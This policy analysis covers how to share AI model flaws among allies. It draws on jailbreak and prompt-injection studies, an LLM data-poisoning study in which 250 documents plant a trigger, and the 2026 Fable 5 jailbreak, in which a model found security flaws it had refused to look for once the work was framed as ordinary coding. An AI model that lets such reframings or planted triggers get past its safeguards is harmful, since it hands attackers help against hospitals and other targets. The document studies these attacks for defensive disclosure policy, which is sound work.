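The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. Most of them start in December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and "actively exploited" flaws since 11 September 2026. *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) quotes the definition of an actively exploited flaw, which requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has abused the flaw without the system owner's permission. A manufacturer that learns of a flaw from a researcher does not have to report it if there is no sign of an attack.

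For an exploited flaw, the manufacturer files three reports. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) gives the deadlines, and Article 14 of the Act describes the contents:

- Within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, an early warning that says little more than that the problem exists and where the product is on sale.
- Within 72 hours, the general nature of the flaw and the exploit, with any steps that users can take.
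- Within 14 days of a fix or partial defence becoming available, a fuller description of the flaw, its severity and the remedy.

The manufacturer files reports through a shared website, the Single Reporting Platform. They go to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to one national response team, which normally passes them to its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale (ENISA, *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet*, 2026).

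The national team can delay that last step in exceptional circumstances if it has good security reasons. The European Commission adopted more detailed conditions for such delays in December 2025. Under Article 16, the manufacturer can ask for a delay, for example because coordinated disclosure is still under way. In the most sensitive cases, such as when spreading the details would create a serious and immediate risk, even ENISA gets only an outline at first.

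### The objection to a store of unpatched flaws

In 2021, Katie Moussouris told The Record that her biggest worry about China's rules was that other countries would copy them. If the United States and its partners did so, she said, they would create "an unprecedented treasure trove of unpatched bugs" for adversaries to steal.

Several dozen security specialists made a similar objection to the draft EU law in an open letter in October 2023. They feared that vulnerability reports could be stolen, or that European intelligence agencies could misuse them. They asked legislators to ban the use of reports for spying or attacks, and to require a report only after a fix existed.

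The final text partly addresses the concerns in the letter. The 2022 draft would have sent every report to ENISA first, whereas the Act gives national teams a larger role and lets them withhold details. Its definition of exploitation also excludes good-faith research. But the Act keeps the 24-hour deadline and does not appear to contain the ban on intelligence use requested in the letter.

The EU's narrow reporting trigger answers much of the objection about theft. Simon, Silverstein and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* that by 22 May 2026 developers had confirmed fixes for only 97 of an estimated 6,202 serious flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found in open-source software. A law that made companies report every flaw could put thousands of such flaws in one government database. The EU's platform should hold only the few that somebody is already exploiting,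 and mostly in outline until a fix is available.

Reporting still carries some risk, because one attacker may know about the flaw while others do not, and a thief who reads the 72-hour report learns where to look for it. The final report is also useful to a thief if customers are slow to install the fix. The letter's concern about spying is harder to dismiss, because some national response teams have close ties to intelligence agencies. Britain's team, for example, is part of GCHQ, although Britain is outside the EU.

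It is too early to judge how the system works in practice. ENISA opened the platform on the day the duty began, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026), but does not seem to have published how many reports it has received.

### Sharing with a company that operates in both places

| | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The company learns of a flaw in its product | The company learns that an attacker has used the flaw |
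| First deadline | Two days | 24 hours |
| Detail due before a fix | Technical characteristics | General nature of the flaw and exploit |
| First recipient | MIIT | A national response team and ENISA |
| Later recipients | The police ministry and CNCERT/CC, whose partners include an MSS office | Response teams in other member states, unless the first team delays |
| Intelligence use | No known limit | No explicit ban |

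Suppose the Australian Signals Directorate finds the hidden-sentence flaw, and the developer sells the model in both Germany and China. If nobody has used the flaw, the EU Act does not require the developer to report it. The Chinese rules may give the developer two days to explain the flaw to MIIT. Cary and Del Rosso found that foreign companies do file such reports. The developer's lawyers might argue that the deadline does not apply to a flaw that only its head office knows about, but the Australians would be unwise to rely on that.

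The Australians can still limit the damage by changing the order in which they tell people. They can first tell the hospitals to disconnect the model from email, since the hospitals do not sell anything in China. They can then ask the developer whether the affected version is on sale in China, and how soon it could respond to a flaw of this general kind. A developer that runs the model on its own servers might add a classifier within two days of getting the details, so the flaw would already be much less useful when MIIT received it. This would not work for software that each hospital has to update itself. Withholding the details for months to avoid a Chinese filing would leave the flaw open to anyone else who finds it.

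The choice is different if the Australians have seen an attacker using the flaw. Once they tell the developer, the developer probably has the "reliable evidence" that starts the EU's 24-hour deadline. A secret they meant to share with one company could then reach ENISA and as many as 27 national teams. At CERT/CC's illustrative rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance that at least one of those 28 bodies leaks is about 2.8%. Originator control would help little, because a company cannot ignore European law at the request of a foreign agency. The Australians could leave out the evidence of attacks, but that would remove the developer's best reason to hurry. It would usually be better to include the evidence and have the developer ask the first national team to delay sharing.

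A Chinese filing could do more harm here, especially if the attacker works for the MSS. The agency would learn from the filing that someone had discovered the flaw it was exploiting, and could then break into as many hospitals as possible before the fix arrived.

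## How flaws in AI models differ from flaws in software

Governments and companies designed most of the rules described so far to handle flaws in ordinary software. A flaw in an AI model can differ in five ways that affect how widely to share it. One attack may work on many developers' models. A developer can often change its model for every user at once, but may not be able to remove the flaw completely. Nobody can fix copies that other people have downloaded. Outsiders may find the same flaw, or an equally useful one, much sooner. It can also be hard to prove how serious the flaw is.

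### Attacks that work on several developers' models

AI companies build their models separately but train them in similar ways to follow instructions, so an attack on one model often works on others. Some of the best evidence comes from a public prompt injection competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In the competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to get 13 models to do something harmful, usually without the user noticing, and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

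The researchers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. How often an attack worked depended heavily on which model it had originally worked on. The 44 attacks that had originally worked on Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had originally worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked 25% to 64% of the time on other weak models but never on Opus 4.5.

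These figures may overstate how easily attacks carry over between models, because participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another. Still, they suggest that an attack on a well-defended model threatens nearly every developer, so telling only that model's developer leaves many others exposed. An attack on a weak model mainly threatens that model's developer and the developers of similar models.

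Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and gave the full set to the British and American government AI institutes. They published only 95 attacks on Qwen that had failed against every closed model, which kept the most dangerous attacks out of public view. But an attack tried only on Opus 4.5 would not automatically have gone to OpenAI or Google, even though it probably worked on their models too. The two institutes were in a better position to notice this and warn those companies.

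The Log4j flaw also affected thousands of products, but one organisation could write the fix for everybody. With a jailbreak or prompt injection, each developer has to build its own defence, and so needs enough detail to test it. As a result, more people need the most sensitive information.

### Fast fixes that are only partial

A software patch protects a computer only after somebody installs it, as WannaCry showed in British hospitals. A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers can protect every user at once by adding a classifier.

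People disagree about how quickly developers can fix jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, say companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Google has said that such fixes need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a developer can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both sides may be partly right, since blocking one version of an attack is much easier than removing the weakness behind it.

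Tests by FAR.AI, a non-profit that Gleave runs, suggest that many fixes are narrow. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) mostly adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them, because they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording. The underlying ideas often still worked. In the same tests, an expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons requests on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer version did no better in the other four areas tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, told Anthropic and OpenAI about an automated attack before publishing it in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*. Both companies added defences, but AISI does not think a single patch can remove the problem.

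Stronger safeguards can also block legitimate work. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that a type of misuse may be easier to prevent when few people have a good reason to make similar requests. Cybersecurity is especially difficult because a hospital's security team asks many of the same questions as a criminal. A filter that blocked the hidden sentence by rejecting every letter containing an instruction would also reject a family doctor's request to email the patient an appointment.

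It therefore makes sense to tell the developer of a hosted model very early, because one change can protect hospitals in all five countries. But a slightly altered attack may still work after the fix, so the hospitals should probably keep their own precautions, and there is less reason to publish the details then than there is with software.

### Copies that nobody can fix

AISI explains that anyone who has a copy of an open-weight model can cheaply remove its trained refusals and switch off any separate monitoring. The developer can release a safer version, but attackers have no reason to use it because they want the old version's weakness. With Windows, by contrast, a criminal who doesn't install a patch mostly puts his own computer at risk.

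Keeping a jailbreak of an open-weight model secret often protects very little, because an attacker who can remove the model's refusals does not need a jailbreak. The main exception is a jailbreak that also works on closed models. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) cites earlier studies in which attacks developed on open models also worked on closed ones. An attacker can therefore develop the attack on his own computer, where no company can notice him and suspend his account. The paper also examines whether defenders can use the same effect, with small models helping to screen prompts meant for larger ones.

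Prompt injection is different because the person running the model is the victim. If the hospitals in the example ran an open-weight model on their own machines, the developer might not know who they were. Publishing the hidden sentence would put each hospital at risk until it replaced the model, added a filter or disconnected the model from email. An allied government that knows which hospitals use the model could help them more than the developer could, so it should hear about the flaw well before the public.

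Open-weight models are also not far behind the best closed ones. In 2026 AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. So if a jailbreak makes a closed model help with hacking, keeping the jailbreak secret may deny attackers that help for only a few months. AISI thinks even a delay is useful because it gives defenders time to prepare. It also mentions early evidence that removing some harmful material from the training data can stop a model from learning dangerous skills, but how well this works is unclear.

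### How soon someone else finds a jailbreak

AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, though they have become harder to find in some models. It compared the safeguards against biological misuse on two models released six months apart. An expert broke the older model's safeguards in ten minutes with a publicly known attack, while breaking the newer model's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

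Safeguards have improved unevenly. In a talk called *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who works on these tests at AISI, said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. He credited the improvements mainly to companies' investment in safeguards and expected attackers to keep adapting.

Timm and colleagues made a larger comparison in July 2026, using leading models from four companies. They combined 67 building blocks, most of them based on public jailbreaks, into 1,500 attacks. A computer chose 1,000 at random and an experienced tester chose the other 500. The researchers tried the attacks on harmful requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. They tested every attack on a few requests, then tested the promising attacks in two larger rounds. An attack counted as a universal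 jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one area.

The researchers also estimated how much an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would spend to find one universal jailbreak by random search. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a minimum of about $14,000 for the two models on which they found no such jailbreak.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
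|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The counts are probably too low. People who checked 600 responses found that the automatic grading had missed about 24% of the real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. At those error rates, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would appear to work on about 69% and would not count as universal. The researchers also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which can work better against strong safeguards. The counts of zero therefore do not mean no universal jailbreak exists. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention one that made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks.

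These results show how easily someone can find a jailbreak. They don't show how often two people find the same one, which RAND and others measured for software. The prompt injection competition offers a little direct evidence of this overlap. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three different scenarios. Four of the families each came from a single participant, but nine people contributed to the fifth. The nine may all have started from the same well-known techniques, and five families are far too few to estimate a rate.

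For the weaker models, the exact rate of rediscovery may not matter much. About one in 16 random attacks on Grok 4.5 was a universal jailbreak, so an attacker who tried 50 would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. Keeping one jailbreak secret, or fixing only that one, would hardly slow him down. It would be more useful to warn the developer, and perhaps its customers, that a whole class of attacks works.

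A leaked jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would save an attacker much more work. If jailbreaks transfer between models as prompt injections do, it would also be the kind most likely to work on other models, and so the most useful to both other developers and attackers. That is a good reason to share it quickly with developers who can test their own models, and to keep the working example from everyone else.

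### Proving that a flaw is serious

Most AI models choose their words with some randomness, so the same attack may succeed on one try and fail on the next. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had originally beaten, many failed. Even for the Claude and GPT models, where reruns worked relatively often, the researchers reported only that the success rate was at least 50%.

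An attack on an AI model may work only some of the time, so a developer that tests a report once could easily dismiss a real flaw. If an attack works half the time, five tries will miss it only about 3% of the time. If it works one time in ten, five tries will miss it 59% of the time, and the developer needs 29 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it work. An attacker can keep trying. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says skilled attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would have had only about a 7% chance of success.

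Severity also depends on what the model provides when the attack works. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate. Their outside experts sometimes disagreed about how harmful the chemical and explosives requests were, because some of the information also has ordinary industrial uses. Software exploits can be unreliable too, but people can usually agree more easily that a stranger has taken control of a computer than that an answer would help someone build a weapon.

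According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, one developer may treat a jailbreak as an emergency while another barely reacts, although several companies have now proposed a common severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. Until developers agree on how to measure severity, whoever finds a jailbreak should report how many times they tried the attack and how often it worked. The developer will usually also need a working example, but a hospital in an allied country can take a simple precaution without one and should not have to wait for developers to agree on severity.

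### The decision to publish a data-poisoning study

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, AISI, the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for AI) and two universities publicly reported a weakness that could affect almost any developer. Companies train models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where an attacker can add text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models much harder to poison.

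Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption by training models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. They also varied the amount of clean data for the smaller models and trained each version three times, making 72 models in total.

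A hundred poisoned documents did not work, but 250 worked reliably at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data. An earlier study assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1%, or about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

The researchers found a similar pattern when they poisoned the later training of Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, this time with a trigger that made the models comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

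The study had important limits. The models the researchers trained from scratch were far smaller than today's leading systems. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and planting a more complicated one, such as sabotaging code, might take more documents. The researchers did not test whether a trigger planted early would survive the safety training companies normally do afterwards. In one experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened the trigger.

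Souly and colleagues acknowledged that publication could encourage attackers. They gave several reasons for going ahead:

- They had not shown a complete attack on a realistic model.
- Other researchers had already published the kinds of attack they used, and had argued that poisoning web data was practical.
- They did not release code or data that would make an attack easier.
- Developers needed to know about a danger that they might have thought impossible, and publication could encourage research on defences.
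- An attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, and a defender can then inspect both the data and the finished model.

The argument about developers is the strongest. Anyone who trains on web data may be exposed, including small companies and universities that no private list would cover, and these developers had been relying on an assumption that understated the risk. The argument about who moves first is weaker. It holds for documents that are already online, but an attacker who reads the study can still poison the data for future models. Inspection also helps only if defenders know how to find the poisoned text, a problem the paper leaves to future research.

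### Does publication help defenders less in AI?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned AI researchers against copying the software security practice of publishing flaws. Their paper concerned research that people could misuse, such as work on text generators, rather than flaws in the models themselves. When OpenAI delayed the full release of its GPT-2 language model in 2019, critics used arguments from software security to say the company should publish it.

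Their framework compares how much publication would help attackers and defenders. The harm depends on whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, and whether they could use it. The benefit depends on whether defenders already have the knowledge, how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to get people to adopt it. Publication most helps attackers who can use a discovery but couldn't make it themselves, and for a working jailbreak that could be almost anybody.

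Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publishing software flaws often helps defenders, because patches are usually quick to write, solve the whole problem and are easy to distribute, and because attackers could often have found the flaw on their own. AI misuse tends to exploit human habits, which are much harder to change. For example, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone, and no patch can stop employees from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

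Their conclusion fits some model flaws better than others. It applies most strongly to attacks on a well-defended model, since few attackers could find them on their own and the fix may be incomplete. It also applies to a prompt injection that works on an open-weight model, because each user has to arrange a defence. It is weaker for a jailbreak of a poorly defended hosted model. Attackers can easily find one without help, and the developer can change the safeguards for every user at once, which is easier than getting thousands of hospitals to install a patch. If such a developer has ignored private reports, publication may do more good than harm.

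The data-poisoning study is a hard case for the framework. Few criminals could afford to train 72 models to learn how many poisoned documents an attack needs, so publication probably gave some of them useful information. No complete defence was available either. But a private warning could not have reached everyone who trains a model, and the published experiments stopped well short of a usable attack. The decision to publish seems right, though it would have been harder to defend if the experiments had shown that a trigger could survive realistic safety training.

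Shevlane and Dafoe also point out that researchers can share some knowledge with only a limited group, so their case against publication does not apply to warning allies in private.

| Property | Ordinary software flaw | AI model flaw | Effect on sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | Usually one maker can write the fix | One attack may work on several developers' models | Tell more developers, in private |
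| Fix | Usually complete, but users must install it | Can protect all users of a hosted model at once, but is often partial | Tell the developer early, and be slower to publish details after the fix |
| Recall | Owners can usually patch their copies | Nobody can fix an attacker's copy of an open-weight model | Warn organisations that run the model before publishing; secrecy about its jailbreaks protects little |
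| Rediscovery | Often takes years, though AI is probably shortening this | Can take minutes for weak safeguards and many hours for strong ones | Share more freely for weak models; restrict working attacks on strong ones |
| Proof | A working exploit is usually convincing | An attack may work only sometimes, and experts may disagree about the harm | Give working examples to a few testers, and send others defensive advice without waiting |

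## The Fable 5 jailbreak and the US order of June 2026

In June 2026, a report of a jailbreak led the US government to bar all foreigners from two of Anthropic's AI models. The ban covered allied governments, including Britain, whose testers had been looking for weaknesses in the safeguards. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, by several accounts, this was the first export control aimed at particular AI models instead of chips.

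### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had classifiers meant to block dangerous hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only vetted members of Project Glasswing could use it, for defensive work.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
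| 11 June | Amazon calls US officials about a jailbreak its researchers have found |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreigners from both models, and Anthropic shuts them down worldwide |
| 15–17 June | G7 leaders meet in France and discuss access for allies |
| 26 June | The department lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

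Researchers at Amazon, which supplies much of Anthropic's computing power, found that Fable 5 would identify security flaws it had refused to look for if they presented the job as ordinary programming work. FeedBagel's *Amazon alert leads White House to force takedown of Anthropic's Fable 5* dates Amazon's call to the night of Thursday 11 June. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met officials including the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and soon afterwards President Trump approved the decision to cut off access. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* attributes this account to the Wall Street Journal.

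The order reached Anthropic at 5:21pm on Friday, less than a day after Amazon's call. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the company to apply for a licence before giving either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person anywhere, as quoted by News Times (2026). The restriction covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's commentary. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

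Two weeks later Lutnick allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list at any time, and that the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. All the organisations on the list were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether.

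### What each side says about the jailbreak

David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, made most of the administration's public case. He wrote on X that the government had told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware reported that Sacks said the government had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic fixed the problem. Officials also reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable 5, so could foreign adversaries, according to CyberScoop.

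In his letter, Lutnick gave a different reason, the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models (Freifeld and Shepardson, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). The two reasons are compatible, but only Lutnick's explains why the order covered Mythos 5. A jailbreak of Fable 5 matters because it might expose abilities that Mythos 5's vetted users already have, so fixing Fable 5's safeguards would not keep Mythos 5 from those intelligence services.

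Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published on the evening of the order, said that the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the company had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and all eight models tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

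Katie Moussouris, who had warned in 2021 against copying China's reporting rules, reviewed Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read it. The researchers had used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Turning the model's answers into scripts took several manual steps. In her view, the paper showed the routine work of finding a bug, fixing it and testing the fix, not a jailbreak. She argued that blocking this work would make the model worse for defenders.

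Her prediction was partly right. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, so a fix was possible. But the company acknowledges that the classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. In July, Moussouris complained about "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

In *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* (Stamos, Aboukhadijeh and colleagues, 2026), more than 60 security professionals asked Lutnick to lift the order. They wrote that other models could do what Amazon had shown and that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones. They wanted future rules to be based on scientific tests and to give companies time to fix problems. The letter is good evidence of what defenders wanted but weak evidence about the jailbreak, because Moussouris wrote that her fellow signatories had not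 read the paper.

The critics' two main arguments are also in tension. If Fable 5 could do little that other models could not, losing it for under three weeks should not have hurt defenders much. Alex Stamos, the letter's first signatory, offered a way to reconcile them in *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (Axios, 2026). He said that Fable 5 would not search the whole Linux kernel for security flaws, and that only the Mythos models could turn sample exploits into fully automatic attacks. On that view, the serious loss to defenders was Mythos 5, which Amazon's technique did not unlock.

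Amazon's position is the hardest to establish. The public learned of its warning through newspapers, and Stamos's remark that Amazon did not claim to have unlocked such a search is second-hand. Amazon has since joined Anthropic in drafting a common way to rate jailbreaks, so it presumably accepts that the industry lacked one.

### What remains secret

The accounts conflict most directly over whether Anthropic refused to act. Sacks says it did, while Anthropic calls the order a misunderstanding and says it had received no report of a jailbreak that led to a harmful result. Moussouris's account suggests Anthropic already had Amazon's paper and was seeking an outside opinion before the order came. Both sides could be describing the same conversation, because a company that thinks a finding is trivial may say there is nothing to fix, and an official who thinks the finding is dangerous will hear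 that as a refusal. No record of what they told each other is public.

The government's technical assessment is also secret. In a letter of 18 June published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of Congress asked the Commerce Department for the factual basis of the claimed risk and for its technical evaluation. A month later Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not legally required to, according to S&P Global (2026).

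The Vulnerabilities Equities Process gives other agencies, including the State Department, a chance to object. But in June 2026 there may have been no meeting where anyone was responsible for asking how the order would affect allies.

Because of the secrecy, it is also unclear from public information whether security was the real motive for the order. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and Senator Mark Warner asked whether the order had a motive other than security, CyberScoop reported.

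### What allied governments knew

Britain knew a good deal about the models before the order. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had tested both before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The government had used what it learned, particularly about Mythos, to work with the National Cyber Security Centre on advice for companies and regulators, much like a tearline, the part of an intelligence report written for wider release.

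AISI had also found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. On the day the model came out, AISI's Xander Davies wrote on X that he and a colleague had needed only a few hours to make it give malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious task. The Stack quoted him as describing "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak". Anthropic's statement that no tester had found a universal jailbreak is consistent with this, but doesn't mention AISI's progress towards one.

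AISI's jailbreak looks more serious than Amazon's from the public descriptions. Amazon got help with work that programmers do every day, while AISI got help with several steps of plainly malicious activity. Yet it was Amazon's report that alarmed the US government, and it is unclear whether AISI's work played any part in the decision.

It is much less clear what the United States told its allies about the order. There is no public sign that it warned them beforehand or showed them Amazon's paper. Four days after the order, the British minister said only that the government was in touch with Washington and monitoring the situation. When a peer asked whether Britain had sought an assurance that the controls would end once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak, she declined to discuss American decisions. Officials may well have held private briefings, which a minister would be unlikely to describe in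 Parliament.

Allied governments probably did not need the details of the jailbreak to protect themselves, because nobody could use it on Fable 5 once Anthropic had switched the model off. But they did need to know how serious the problem was and how long the shutdown would last, so that they could decide whether to move their defenders to other tools.

Theo Bearman, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, pointed out that the ban also prevented AISI from helping Anthropic fix the weaknesses that worried the US government.

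### How allies responded

British Prime Minister Keir Starmer asked for an exemption for British people and companies. An American official said exempting even a G7 ally would be "completely illogical", according to Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026), a repost of a New York Post story. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that officials suggested any relaxation was more likely to apply to everyone at once.

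Whether the official's reasoning holds depends on the order's purpose. Peter Swire, quoted in Scientific American, thought the aim was to stop everyone, including Americans, from using the models, and that export controls were the available legal tool. If so, giving tens of millions of British users access would have defeated the purpose. If the aim was to keep the models from Chinese and Russian spies, the case for excluding Britain is weaker. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, although his order covered all foreigners. The article also expresses doubt that using a model over the internet counts as an export.

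Neither aim explains why the government could not have made a narrow exception for allied testers. It made a broader one on 26 June, when it let the listed American organisations give Mythos 5 to their foreign employees. A British engineer at one of those organisations could therefore use the model before AISI's staff could, unless AISI had a separate, undisclosed licence.

The European Union had spent weeks negotiating for access to Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost it within days. At the G7 summit President Macron of France said it was good that American officials recognised the dangers of advanced models, but called the order "strictly nationalist". He promised more money for French AI and asked for the countries' security agencies to cooperate directly, Newsday (2026) reported. The analyst Andrea Renda told Fortune (2026) that the other six G7 members were "quite annoyed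 and upset".

G7 leaders discussed letting "trusted partners" use the most advanced American models to strengthen their defences against rivals such as China, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Such a scheme would help allies find software flaws themselves, but they would not necessarily learn when somebody had jailbroken one of the models. Macron's proposal of direct contact between agencies was better suited to sharing that information.

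The harm to allied defenders was probably modest, since they lost access for under three weeks and still had older models, but no estimate seems to be public. The damage to trust may last longer, because a government that has seen access disappear in 90 minutes has reason to build its defences around open-weight models it can run itself.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak was. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking.

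The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. To find the level, an assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score of 4 is for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up. A score of zero ends the assessment, and the jailbreak is CJS-0.
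- Breadth is how many targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. If it works on only one software flaw, it scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. It scores highest if it is public or obvious, and zero if it took months of specialist work or a trusted finder is keeping it secret.

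The total score sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise but not lower. They might raise it because the model has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, because no fix is likely soon, or because the jailbreak is worse in combination with another. This rule makes it harder for a developer to play down a problem in its own product after the scoring, but the developer can still give low scores in the first place.

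Anthropic uses Log4Shell, the flaw that an Alibaba engineer found in 2021, to show that capability gain depends on what other tools can already do. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. The same finding today would be rated CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

A jailbreak's rating can go out of date. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks, so a jailbreak that offers a large gain in January may offer little by August. Its discoverability score can rise if someone who knows the secret technique leaks it. An ally that receives a rating should also get its date and the list of models used for comparison.

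### Scoring the Amazon finding

| Axis | What the published facts suggest |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right |
| Breadth | Above zero, since the technique exposed several flaws, although it produced an exploit for only one |
| Ease of weaponization | Mixed, because the prompting was simple but the researchers had to do several steps by hand |
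| Discoverability | High, because the technique was simple and the press described it within days |

A zero for capability gain, the first axis, makes the finding CJS-0 whatever the other scores are. If that score were even slightly above zero, the other three axes would count, and the high score for discoverability would raise the rating. The result therefore depends almost entirely on Anthropic's comparison.

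That comparison is convincing for the flaws in Amazon's paper, since eight models reproduced the exploit and anyone with the paper could check. It is less conclusive about the technique, because the researchers used known and planted flaws, which may have been easier to find than the flaws a spy would look for. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities particular to Mythos, and Stamos agrees, but the public has seen no test of it on harder targets. Anthropic also says that the Commerce Department's own testing centre, CAISI, examined the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong, but CAISI's view of the jailbreak itself is not public.

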